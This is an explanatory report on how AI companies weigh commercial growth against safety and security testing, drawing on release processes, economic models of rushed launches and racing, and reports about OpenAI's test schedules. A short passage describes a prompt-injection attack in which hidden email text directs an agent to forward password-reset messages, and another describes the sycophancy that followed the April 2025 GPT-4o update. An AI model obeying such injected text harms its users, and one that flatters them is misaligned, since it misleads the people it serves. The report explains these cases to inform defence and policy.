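# Commercial growth versus security in widely deployed AI applications that behave unpredictably

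## What is traded against what when a chatbot is released?

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. An AI agent also acts for its user, by browsing the web, sending email or running code. Both run on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. OpenAI sells access to such models through ChatGPT, Google through Gemini and Anthropic through Claude, and many smaller firms build products on these models.

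AI companies must decide whether to release each new version now or spend longer testing and fixing it. An early release brings in users and revenue sooner. Further work lowers the chance of harm, but it takes time and money and can make the product less appealing. All software companies face some form of this choice, but it is harder for AI companies because the same application can behave well in one conversation and badly in the next, so a single inspection can't establish that it is sound.

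### What counts as growth

Commercial growth means gains in users, time spent, revenue and market share, which usually rise together. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers, and that users spent four times as long in it as in the next largest AI app. It also reported that business customers supplied over 40% of revenue, and that an advertising trial was earning at a rate of more than $100 million a year within six weeks.

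These quantities can also diverge. A free user costs money to serve and brings in nothing until they subscribe or see an advertisement. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" now ranked ahead of "proxy metrics" such as weekly users. Discounting counts money for less the later it arrives. At a rate of 20% a year, $100 million received a year from now is worth about $83 million today. Postponing a launch therefore lowers this measure even if the company loses no customers as a result. Brockman also asked staff to plan six months ahead instead of two years, though OpenAI will keep some long-term bets, such as drug development. The company plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. At the end of November, its revenue was about $50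 billion a year, nearly 20% under target, and it expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year.

Chatbots have a very large audience. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, two months after the company announced its first billion, according to CTV News. The figure was still about 1.2 billion at a press briefing on December 2, where OpenAI added that more than 100 million people and business seats now pay. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) puts that at roughly one in twelve. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a billion monthly users for Gemini on August 11, according to *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users* (Hürriyet Daily News). Google's parent company, Alphabet, also reported a billion in October, a gain of 350 million in a year, according to *Gemini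 app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Other companies' products also send requests to Google's models through a programming interface, which by October handled nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute.

The two user counts are not comparable because Google's is monthly and OpenAI's is weekly. OpenAI's number may also exceed the number of people behind it. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, which says the company counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so one person with two devices could be counted twice. Whether OpenAI still counts this way is unclear. Double counting matters a good deal to advertisers but less to the study of harm, because failures happen in conversations, and there are so many conversations that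 even a very rare failure happens often.

### Safety and security

Safety means freedom from harm caused by the application's own behaviour, whether or not anyone intends the harm. If a parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a small child and it answers with the adult dose, that is a safety failure even though nobody has attacked the application.

Security means resistance to people who deliberately try to misuse the application or turn it against its users. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to forward all password-reset messages to a stranger. If the agent complies, the sender has taken control of it. Engineers call this attack prompt injection. Security also covers attacks by users themselves, such as trying to coax the application into giving instructions for making a poison.

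The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, makes a similar distinction between malicious use and malfunctions. It adds a category of systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, which no single company's launch decision controls. The same weakness can be both a safety problem and a security problem. An agent that acts on any instruction it comes across is unsafe when it misreads a harmless web page and insecure when a criminal has written the page. The distinction is still worth keeping because the two problems call for different measurements. For accidental harm, a company needs to know how often it occurs in ordinary use. That average is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, who will search for the one wording that works and then use it repeatedly.

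### Why the behaviour is hard to predict

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules and a colleague can read them. If a banking program refuses transfers above a limit, some line of code contains the limit. Most of a language model's behaviour comes instead from billions of numerical weights that training has adjusted little by little. People cannot yet tell from the weights how the model will answer a question about medicine, so they have to ask it and see.

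Asking once is not enough, because chance enters into the answer. The model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. T is a setting called the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the likelier one has an 88% chance at T = 1 and a 98% chance at T = 0.5. Answers therefore vary less at lower temperatures. At ordinary settings, the model still sometimes draws the less likely token, and every later token depends on that draw, so a reply that happens to begin with "Yes" may go on to justify that answer.

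Even at a temperature near zero, a chatbot would still be sensitive to wording. A spelling mistake, a different order of options or a translation into another language can change its answer, even when a human reader would see the same question. Success on hard questions also doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of leading systems "jagged". In early 2026, these systems could answer expert-level science questions but still miscount the objects in a picture.

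Along with the user's question, a chatbot also typically passes the model the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, notes saved from earlier conversations and whatever its tools have fetched. Two people who type the same sentence may therefore give the model quite different inputs. In a long conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of the input, so a small drift in tone can reinforce itself. Web search brings in pages that did not exist when the company ran its tests.

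Developers also have trouble predicting the effects of their own changes. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together.

Chatbots are unpredictable in a limited sense. A developer cannot list in advance the conversations in which a given kind of failure will occur, but can estimate how often it occurs by sampling enough of the model's answers. A language model is not random in the way that a coin is, because most of its answers to most questions are similar.

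### The usual path to release

The same OpenAI account describes how the company prepared ChatGPT updates in 2025, using a process broadly typical of the industry. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI's signals covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it fitted the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it. Someone has to decide how much weight each signal gets, which partly settles the balance between appeal and caution before any testing begins.

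The company first puts the finished candidate through offline evaluation, testing it on a fixed set of prompts before users see it. The prompts measure things such as mathematics, coding and personality, and keeping them fixed lets the company compare versions. Experts on the staff also talk with the model at length to catch problems that don't show up in the scores. OpenAI informally calls these conversations "vibe checks". In red teaming, people or programs attack the system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI used both its own staff and outsiders for this, but only for its most advanced models and for products that introduced new risks.

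Some of these tests have a blocking criterion, which the model must meet before it can launch. Others only inform the people who decide. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while its measurements of deception and hallucination (confident invention of facts) mainly tracked progress. Security problems could therefore block a launch more readily than many safety problems could. That May, OpenAI committed to letting problems with a model's general behaviour block a launch too.

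Next, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. A product team would use much the same figures to forecast growth, so an A/B test is better at showing whether people like a model than whether it is good for them. In a staged rollout, the company then releases the version to a growing share of users, with checks between steps, and continues monitoring after everyone has it.

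If something goes wrong, the company can roll back the chatbot to an earlier version. This is not instant; OpenAI needed around 24 hours for its full rollback in April 2025. A rollback also cannot undo the effects of advice that people have already followed or emails that an agent has already sent. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download loses the ability to roll back, since it cannot recall the copies.

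### Three costs of caution

The most visible drawback of testing a chatbot for longer is delay. While a company tests, it earns nothing from the new version, its rivals may win over customers, and people who would have benefited have to wait. Google had promised its flagship model Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026 and still had not released it in mid-August. By then, Hürriyet Daily News reported, competitors had launched several models that were considered stronger, particularly at writing code, the most lucrative part of the market. The newspaper did not attribute the delay to safety work, so the case illustrates the commercial risk of being late, whatever the reason. It also suggests that the risk depends on a company's position, since Gemini passed a billion users during the wait. Google can offer its assistant to people who already use its other products, which a start-up with a single app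 cannot do.

Testing and filtering a chatbot also take money and computing power. Companies must pay testers and security engineers, and every test answer uses chips that could be serving customers or training the next model. Because answers vary, a careful tester repeats each prompt. Running 10,000 prompts 100 times each produces a million answers for one version. That expense ends with the launch, but a filter that checks each message for signs of misuse runs for as long as the product does and costs more as the number of users grows.

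Safety measures can make a product less useful, which is harder to see in a company's accounts. A chatbot that declines dangerous questions will also decline some innocent ones, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. An agent that asks for confirmation before every purchase is safer but more tedious to use. A company may withhold a feature, or it may train a model to contradict users more often and find that people enjoy it less and return less often.

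A company can often choose which of these drawbacks to accept. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out, based on pre-release tests, that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. This avoided a long delay, but the developers had to pay to run the safeguards, which might also block legitimate questions about biology.

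### Moving along a trade-off and improving on it

Growth and caution trade off directly against each other only as long as a company's methods stay the same. Suppose a filter meant to stop malicious requests receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. At a lenient setting, it stops 800 of the malicious requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 innocent requests. At a strict setting, it stops 950 and wrongly refuses 5%, or about 50,000. The strict setting therefore stops 150 more attacks but annoys users by refusing about 40,000 more innocent requests. Good intentions can't remove this trade-off, and people with different values can reasonably choose different settings.

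Now suppose engineers build a better filter that stops 950 malicious requests and wrongly refuses only 1% of innocent ones. It stops more attacks than the old filter did at its lenient setting, and ordinary users notice no difference. Compared with the old filter's strict setting, it is much better for users and no less secure. Automated tests that find the same faults in a day instead of a week similarly reduce delay, as does a rollback that takes an hour instead of a day.

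Such improvements usually involve tradeoffs of their own. The better filter may need more computing for every message, so the chatbot stays more useful but the company spends more money to run it. The company must also decide how to use an improvement. A team whose tests take half as long can run twice as many before the launch, or launch sooner.

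## Why can it pay a company to release before an application is secure?

Software companies sold insecure products long before chatbots existed. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives explained this at least as well as bad technology. One of his examples was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries could have prevented the fraud, but they grew careless because their customers paid for it. They had much more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security.

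### Why being first is worth so much

Anderson's explanation for early release starts with the fact that a program may cost millions to write but almost nothing to copy. If several companies sell interchangeable programs, they can undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of a copy, and then none of them earns back what it spent on writing the program. A software company therefore needs customers who have a reason not to take the cheapest offer.

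One such reason is network effects, which make a product more useful as more people adopt it. Once developers expected the PC to outsell the Mac, they wrote programs for the PC first, and the larger choice of programs led more people to buy PCs. Another reason is switching costs. An office that has trained its staff on one word processor and stored years of files in its format will put up with a higher price before it moves. Anderson cites a result from economic theory that a company's customer base is worth the total cost to all its customers of leaving. If a million customers would each face $50 of expense and trouble, they are worth about $50 million to the company.

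These conditions tend to produce one dominant company, so a short lead can decide who wins the market. A company can fix a flawed program later, but it may never win back customers who have settled on a rival's product. For this reason, Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), called "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" a perfectly rational attitude in many markets. Anderson had made the same point about Microsoft in 2001, though he described his account as simplified and noted that economists disputed parts of it.

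Security can also make it harder to win a market, because strict controls on what a program may do create work for the developers whose programs attract buyers. Anderson wrote in *Security Economics* (2012) that Windows was insecure because Microsoft had to appeal to developers at least as much as to users, not because its engineers were careless. Anderson and Moore add that once companies have captured a market, they often install excessive security to lock their customers in. The security added in later versions may therefore benefit the seller more than the user.

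### What buyers can't see and what other people pay for

Customers might still reward a company that took longer to release a more secure product, if they could tell it was more secure. Anderson illustrates the problem with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software company that spends heavily on security can't charge more for it if buyers can't tell the difference.

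Anderson and Moore point out that even the seller often doesn't know how secure its software is. The owner of a good car could let a mechanic inspect it, but a software company may have nothing reliable to disclose until somebody finds a way to measure security. Independent certification can help, although its value depends on who pays for it. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, the seller paid the evaluator and so had a reason to look for the one who would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and thought the scheme had handled none of them satisfactorily.

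Publicity seems to work better. Anderson and Moore describe research that found companies fixed flaws faster when the flaws became public. Attacks increased, but the number of reported flaws declined over time.

Even perfectly informed buyers would not care about every kind of harm, because some harms are externalities, or costs that fall on people other than those who decide to incur them. The economist Hal Varian observed that someone might happily pay $100 for software to protect their own computer but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon. Similarly, if a criminal uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the victims may never have used that chatbot, so they can't punish the company by cancelling a subscription.

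### Which of these conditions hold for chatbots?

Anthropic's cost structure fits Anderson's argument fairly well. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Serving customers cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, which is low but well above the near-zero cost of copying a program. The company had also committed to at least $475 billion of future computing, much of which it must pay for whether or not customers use it, so it has a strong reason to keep revenue growing.

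Network effects look weaker. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, but a chatbot can explain a tax form just as well when all of the user's friends use a different one. Some indirect effects remain, since developers have reason to build tools for popular models first. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) warns that such effects could lock the market into an inferior early technology. It also argues that rapid technical progress prevents any company from staying dominant, while the need for data, computing power and talent keeps newcomers out. If both points are right, the few rivals with similar resources threaten a leading company much more than most start-ups do.

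Individuals can try another chatbot in a few minutes, though they leave behind old conversations and whatever information the first chatbot has stored about them. The best evidence on switching comes from developers who use OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data showing that closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens from May to September 2025. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models that achieved about 90% of their performance. The paper presents this as a sign of switching costs. But it also notes that switching is relatively easy on OpenRouter, so buyers may have thought the extra performance was worth the higher price.

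*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) also used OpenRouter data and found that new models gained users rapidly and levelled off within weeks. Apps commonly used several models at once. Both sets of data probably overstate how freely ordinary customers switch models, because people who choose such a marketplace likely want to compare them.

Large customers can often leave too. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or cancel with little or no notice, and that the company now offers discounts to those who commit to a minimum spend for several years. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the cheaper Chinese model DeepSeek. Agents may be harder to replace. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that providers connect models to outside tools in different formats, so developers who switch have to write adapters.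 A shared standard has reduced that work, but an agent's stored memory is still hard to move. Switching could therefore become harder even as prices fall.

Easy switching between chatbots makes an early lead less valuable, because the customers it wins can soon leave, but it also means that a company that delays a release can quickly lose customers to a rival's better model. In principle, customers could also leave over poor security, but they would first have to notice it, and daily use teaches them a lot about a chatbot's speed and tone and almost nothing about how it would respond to a skilled attacker. The case for releasing a chatbot early therefore depends less on permanent lock-in than it did for Windows, and more on immediate revenue, buyers' ignorance and harm to outsiders.

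### How long would a profit-seeking company test?

A simple model shows how these incentives affect the length of testing. Suppose a company tests an application for T weeks before release. Each week of delay costs it c. Without any testing, the application would cause expected harm H, of which the company would bear a share s through lost customers, compensation and fines. Testing removes harm at a rate k. The company chooses T to minimise its total cost:

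cT + sH·exp(−kT)

One more week is worth its cost as long as it saves the company more than c. The saving shrinks as testing goes on, because the easiest problems to find tend to turn up first. The two are equal when

T = (1/k)·ln(ksH/c)

If the result is negative, the company doesn't test. The figures in the table are invented, using an H of $2 billion and a k of 0.2, so each week of testing removes about 18% of the remaining expected harm.

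| Share of harm the company bears | Weekly cost of delay | Weeks of testing | Expected harm after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $50 million | 10.4 | $250 million |
| A quarter | $50 million | 3.5 | $1 billion |
| All | $100 million | 6.9 | $500 million |
| A quarter | $100 million | 0 | $2 billion |

When delay costs $50 million a week, a company that bears a quarter of the harm saves about $160 million net by stopping testing after 3.5 weeks instead of 10.4. The expected harm to everyone else rises by about $560 million. This can happen even if nobody at the company is reckless or mistaken. Courts and legislators can lengthen testing by raising s, the share of the harm that the company pays for.

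The quality of the tests also matters. If k doubles to 0.4, a company that bears all the harm and loses $50 million a week needs only 6.9 weeks of testing, and the remaining harm falls to $125 million. Poor tests can lead a company to test less. If k is only 0.05, a company that bears a quarter of the harm skips testing altogether, because the first week would cost $50 million and save it less than $25 million. This is a particular worry for applications that behave unpredictably, because testing them may make such slow progress that the company decides it isn't worth the delay.

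The model assumes that enough testing would remove nearly all the harm, but a test can't reveal a problem in a situation it didn't cover. It also keeps the cost of delay constant, although a rival's launch can raise it suddenly, and each company's hurry may then increase the other's. It counts only the company's losses from delay. If customers buy a rival's equally good product in the meantime, the company loses money but society loses little, so the best testing time for society is longer than the formula gives. If customers have no good alternative, they lose the benefit of the product while they wait, and the best time for society is shorter. The model also leaves out the possibility of fixing the application after release.

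### Selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models the repair of software after release. A carmaker that discovers a faulty brake must replace the part in every car, so the repair cost grows with the number of cars sold. A software company writes a patch once and can send it to a million customers for almost nothing, so the cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. The company therefore has an incentive to release a program early with more bugs and repair it later, when the market is larger.

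*Sell First, Fix Later* finds that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, probably because it doesn't collect all the benefit that users would get from having the program sooner. In a 2003 version of the paper, Arora and colleagues added a second company. The company whose product offered customers more value then released it earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first and more spending on patches. Customers gained on balance because they got the product sooner and had better support. If the bugs also harm people who never bought the program, however, the best release date for society is later.

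Patches for language models are even cheaper to distribute than patches for conventional software, though other parts of patching may not be as cheap. Most chatbots run on the company's own computers, so the company can replace the model for every user without asking anyone to install anything. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) examined this arrangement for conventional software. In the paper's model, a company that hosts its own program does best by releasing earlier and with more defects than one whose customers run the program themselves, and by patching a smaller proportion of those defects, even though it bears more of the costs they cause.

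Patching is harder because a language model has no faulty line of code to correct. Its developer can train it further, change its standing instructions or add a filter, but any of these may change answers that were fine before, so the developer has to test the application again. A filter can also be expensive to run. If a chatbot handles 20 billion messages a week and the filter costs a hundredth of a cent per message, the company pays $2 million a week.

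Developers can't recall copies of a model that anyone can download, so they can't count on a fix reaching every user. Companies that host their own chatbots have much the same temptation to release early as other software companies, but less assurance that they can fix problems afterwards.

### When the seller doesn't own the model

Many businesses offer chatbots that run on another company's model. If a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings, they will probably blame the agency. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines who would pay to prevent such accidents in a market with one model provider and several competing firms.

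The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model. Next, the firms decide how much more safety training to do themselves, and finally how much to sell. The provider and the firms all try to maximise profit and can foresee how the others will respond. In the basic version, accidents cost the firms money through fines and damaged reputations but cost the provider nothing directly. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because it can charge more for a safer model.

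For each unit that a firm sells, its production and accident costs come to

a + b/(f + n^ρ)^β

Here f is the amount of safety-training data the firm pays for, and n is the amount the provider pays for. The term a covers accident costs that further training can't remove, and b scales the costs that it can remove. A larger β means data reduces accidents faster. If β is 0.5, halving the removable accident costs takes four times as much effective data. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general-purpose data suits a travel agency less well than the agency's own records.

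Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies, and it ignores their losses when deciding how much to invest. Tsoy's formulas give a rough estimate of the effect when firms' products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). With two firms, a reduction in one firm's costs is worth about 1.7 times as much to that firm as to the industry. With five firms, it is worth about 3.7 times as much. But more competition doesn't always produce more safety, because it also reduces each firm's profits and therefore its gain from investing.

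Companies that invest more than is best for industry profit may not be investing too much for the public. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds consumers' benefit from their purchases to the companies' profits, but omits the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. When Tsoy includes that harm in an appendix, the best level of investment could rise or fall. It could fall because safer models lower costs and increase sales, which exposes more people to the accidents that training can't prevent.

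The provider may invest too little in safety training because it pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose five travel agencies would each gain $10 million from training that costs the provider $30 million. The total gain of $50 million exceeds the cost, but if bargaining gives the provider half of each agency's gain, it collects only $25 million and doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off sharing the cost, but each negotiates separately. Making the provider legally responsible for some of the accidents wouldn't necessarily help. If a regulator merely moved existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider would raise its fees to match, and investment would stay the same.

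Tsoy also considers two kinds of minimum safety rule. A standard for the firms' finished chatbots raises investment if firms don't already meet it, and otherwise changes nothing. A standard for the provider's model may lead firms to cut back on their own training, but total investment does not fall. An earlier economic model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one provider and one firm, had suggested that weak regulation could backfire. Tsoy finds no such effect, but does find that very strict rules could reduce profits so far that firms stop using the provider's model or the provider leaves the market. These results assume perfect enforcement, which requires auditors who can measure safety accurately and fines large enough to deter violations.

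Tsoy does not test this theoretical model against data from real companies. It fits a travel agency's chatbot better than ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells directly to the public under its own name. The cost formula also suits ordinary mistakes better than deliberate attacks, because more training data may make mistakes steadily rarer, while attackers target whatever failures remain.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, for which the incentives could be much worse. A company can't lose more than it owns, however much damage it does. Suppose that an untested application has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage and that its maker is worth $200 billion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $2 billion. With the same delay cost of $50 million a week and the same testing rate of 0.2, the company would test for 10.4 weeks, but it would test for 30 if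 it had to bear all the harm.

A company's legal form may narrow this gap. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, states that as a public benefit corporation the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Its directors can therefore consider harm that the company would never have to pay for, although the duty doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. Insurance could also help, since an insurer would charge more for a riskier launch, so the company would pay for some of the danger in advance. But the same filing warns that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

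## Do rivals push companies to cut safety testing?

A company deciding how long to test an application has to guess what its rivals will do, because a week's delay is a bigger disadvantage when one of them is about to launch. In a race to the bottom, several companies each cut, say, a week of testing to get ahead of the others, but none of them gains a lead and all of them release less safe products.

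### A simple model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

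Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all n teams choose the same s. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, and this happens at

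s = µ/(en)

Teams take every precaution if µ is at least as large as their enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). When µ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If the two teams had an enmity of only 0.5, they would not cut safety at all.

The race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For the two teams with an enmity of 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. The stronger team then sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, so it takes less care the closer its rival is.

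In the model, only the first team to finish wins a prize, so a team benefits from its precautions only if it wins. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. These assumptions fit a race to build world-transforming AI better than they fit the launch of a new chatbot. A company can launch its chatbot a month after a rival and still win customers. And if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the scandal hurts its maker more than its competitors, which gives the maker a reason for caution that the model leaves out.

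### When competition does not lower safety

Companies often race to market without a collapse in safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, examines why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from launching early. According to the paper, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. AI companies face the same kinds of pressure, but it appeared weaker in 2019.

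Askell and colleagues' argument also depends on being first bringing at least a moderate advantage, which seems less durable for chatbots than it was for Windows. A company that launches second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and may have a clearer idea of what customers want and what regulators will allow. If these benefits are large enough, a company gains nothing by hurrying.

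Even when companies can gain by rushing a release, they may be able to agree on a common safety standard. They are more likely to keep to it if they trust each other, gain a lot when everyone complies and lose a lot when nobody does. It also helps if a company gains little by cheating and loses little when a rival cheats. Trust is especially difficult for AI companies because outsiders can see when a model launches but not how carefully its maker tested it.

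The chance of exposure matters for the same reason. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two developers who divide a market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe developer may be found out and earn nothing. An unsafe developer that works 1.5 times as fast as a safe rival gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. A chance of exposure above one in six outweighs that gain, ignoring any final prize and what the developer saves on precautions. Competition can even improve safety when accidents are costly to the seller, as they were for the travel agencies in Tsoy's model.

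Economists disagree about whether the threat of a shared catastrophe would slow companies down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that companies would race however large the catastrophe. It would hurt both companies whoever caused it, so it doesn't affect either company's choice between moving now and waiting. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. They race forever if the risk is low, but a high risk rules out racing. Hiding their capabilities from each other makes it harder for them to hold back. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a company believes that its own restraint would reduce the danger or that its rival would cause the same disaster anyway.

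### An experiment with paid participants

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

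The game lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Participants also received a fixed £2, and their total bonus could reach £5.

Playing Unsafe was risky only for players who won or tied, because they could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

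The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that the group facing a maximum risk of 90% would play Unsafe less often than the group facing 60%. They also predicted that a person's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would affect how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups.

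The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the 60% group was barely statistically significant, and the two groups were not closely matched. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. The difference was not significant in a regression that adjusted for nationality and other traits.

The size of the prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one plays Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, for a total of 110.4 points. Even in the 90% group, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds creates only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the player can expect about 99 points. Both players have this incentive at every level of risk.

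Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, which they had not predicted. People were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For players who had just played Safe themselves, the coefficient was 0.607, which means the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. In the statistical model they had registered beforehand, which gave each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe, the coefficient was only 0.282 and narrowly missed significance.

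The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of lead. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a larger lead went with higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han describe their findings as associations, not as proof that one choice caused the next.

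The experiment makes it plausible that people copy a competitor who cuts corners, but it doesn't show how often companies do. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't measure how much competition increased risk-taking. Unsafe choices risked only the player's own winnings, whereas an unsafe chatbot can hurt its users and other people. Players saw their rival's choice after every round, but a company usually has to guess how well its rivals test. An executive also has far more than £5 at stake and must consider lawyers, regulators and their reputation.

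### The reports about OpenAI

The best-known evidence from a real company concerns OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI squeezed the safety testing into one week. Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that members of the safety team felt pressure to meet a launch date that management had already chosen. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had sent out launch party invitations before testing began.

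An OpenAI spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, said that staff had completed all the tests, but on a compressed schedule, and that the company was now "rethinking our whole way of doing it". OpenAI also postponed GPT-4o's voice feature to the autumn for more safety testing.

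In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to evaluate its latest models, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Testers had up to six months for GPT-4. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A person involved in testing o3, a model then close to release, called the new approach reckless.

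OpenAI replied that automating some tests had let it spend less time on them, and that it had tested its models for catastrophic risks and taken steps to reduce those risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that the company pointed to its testing of "near final" models.

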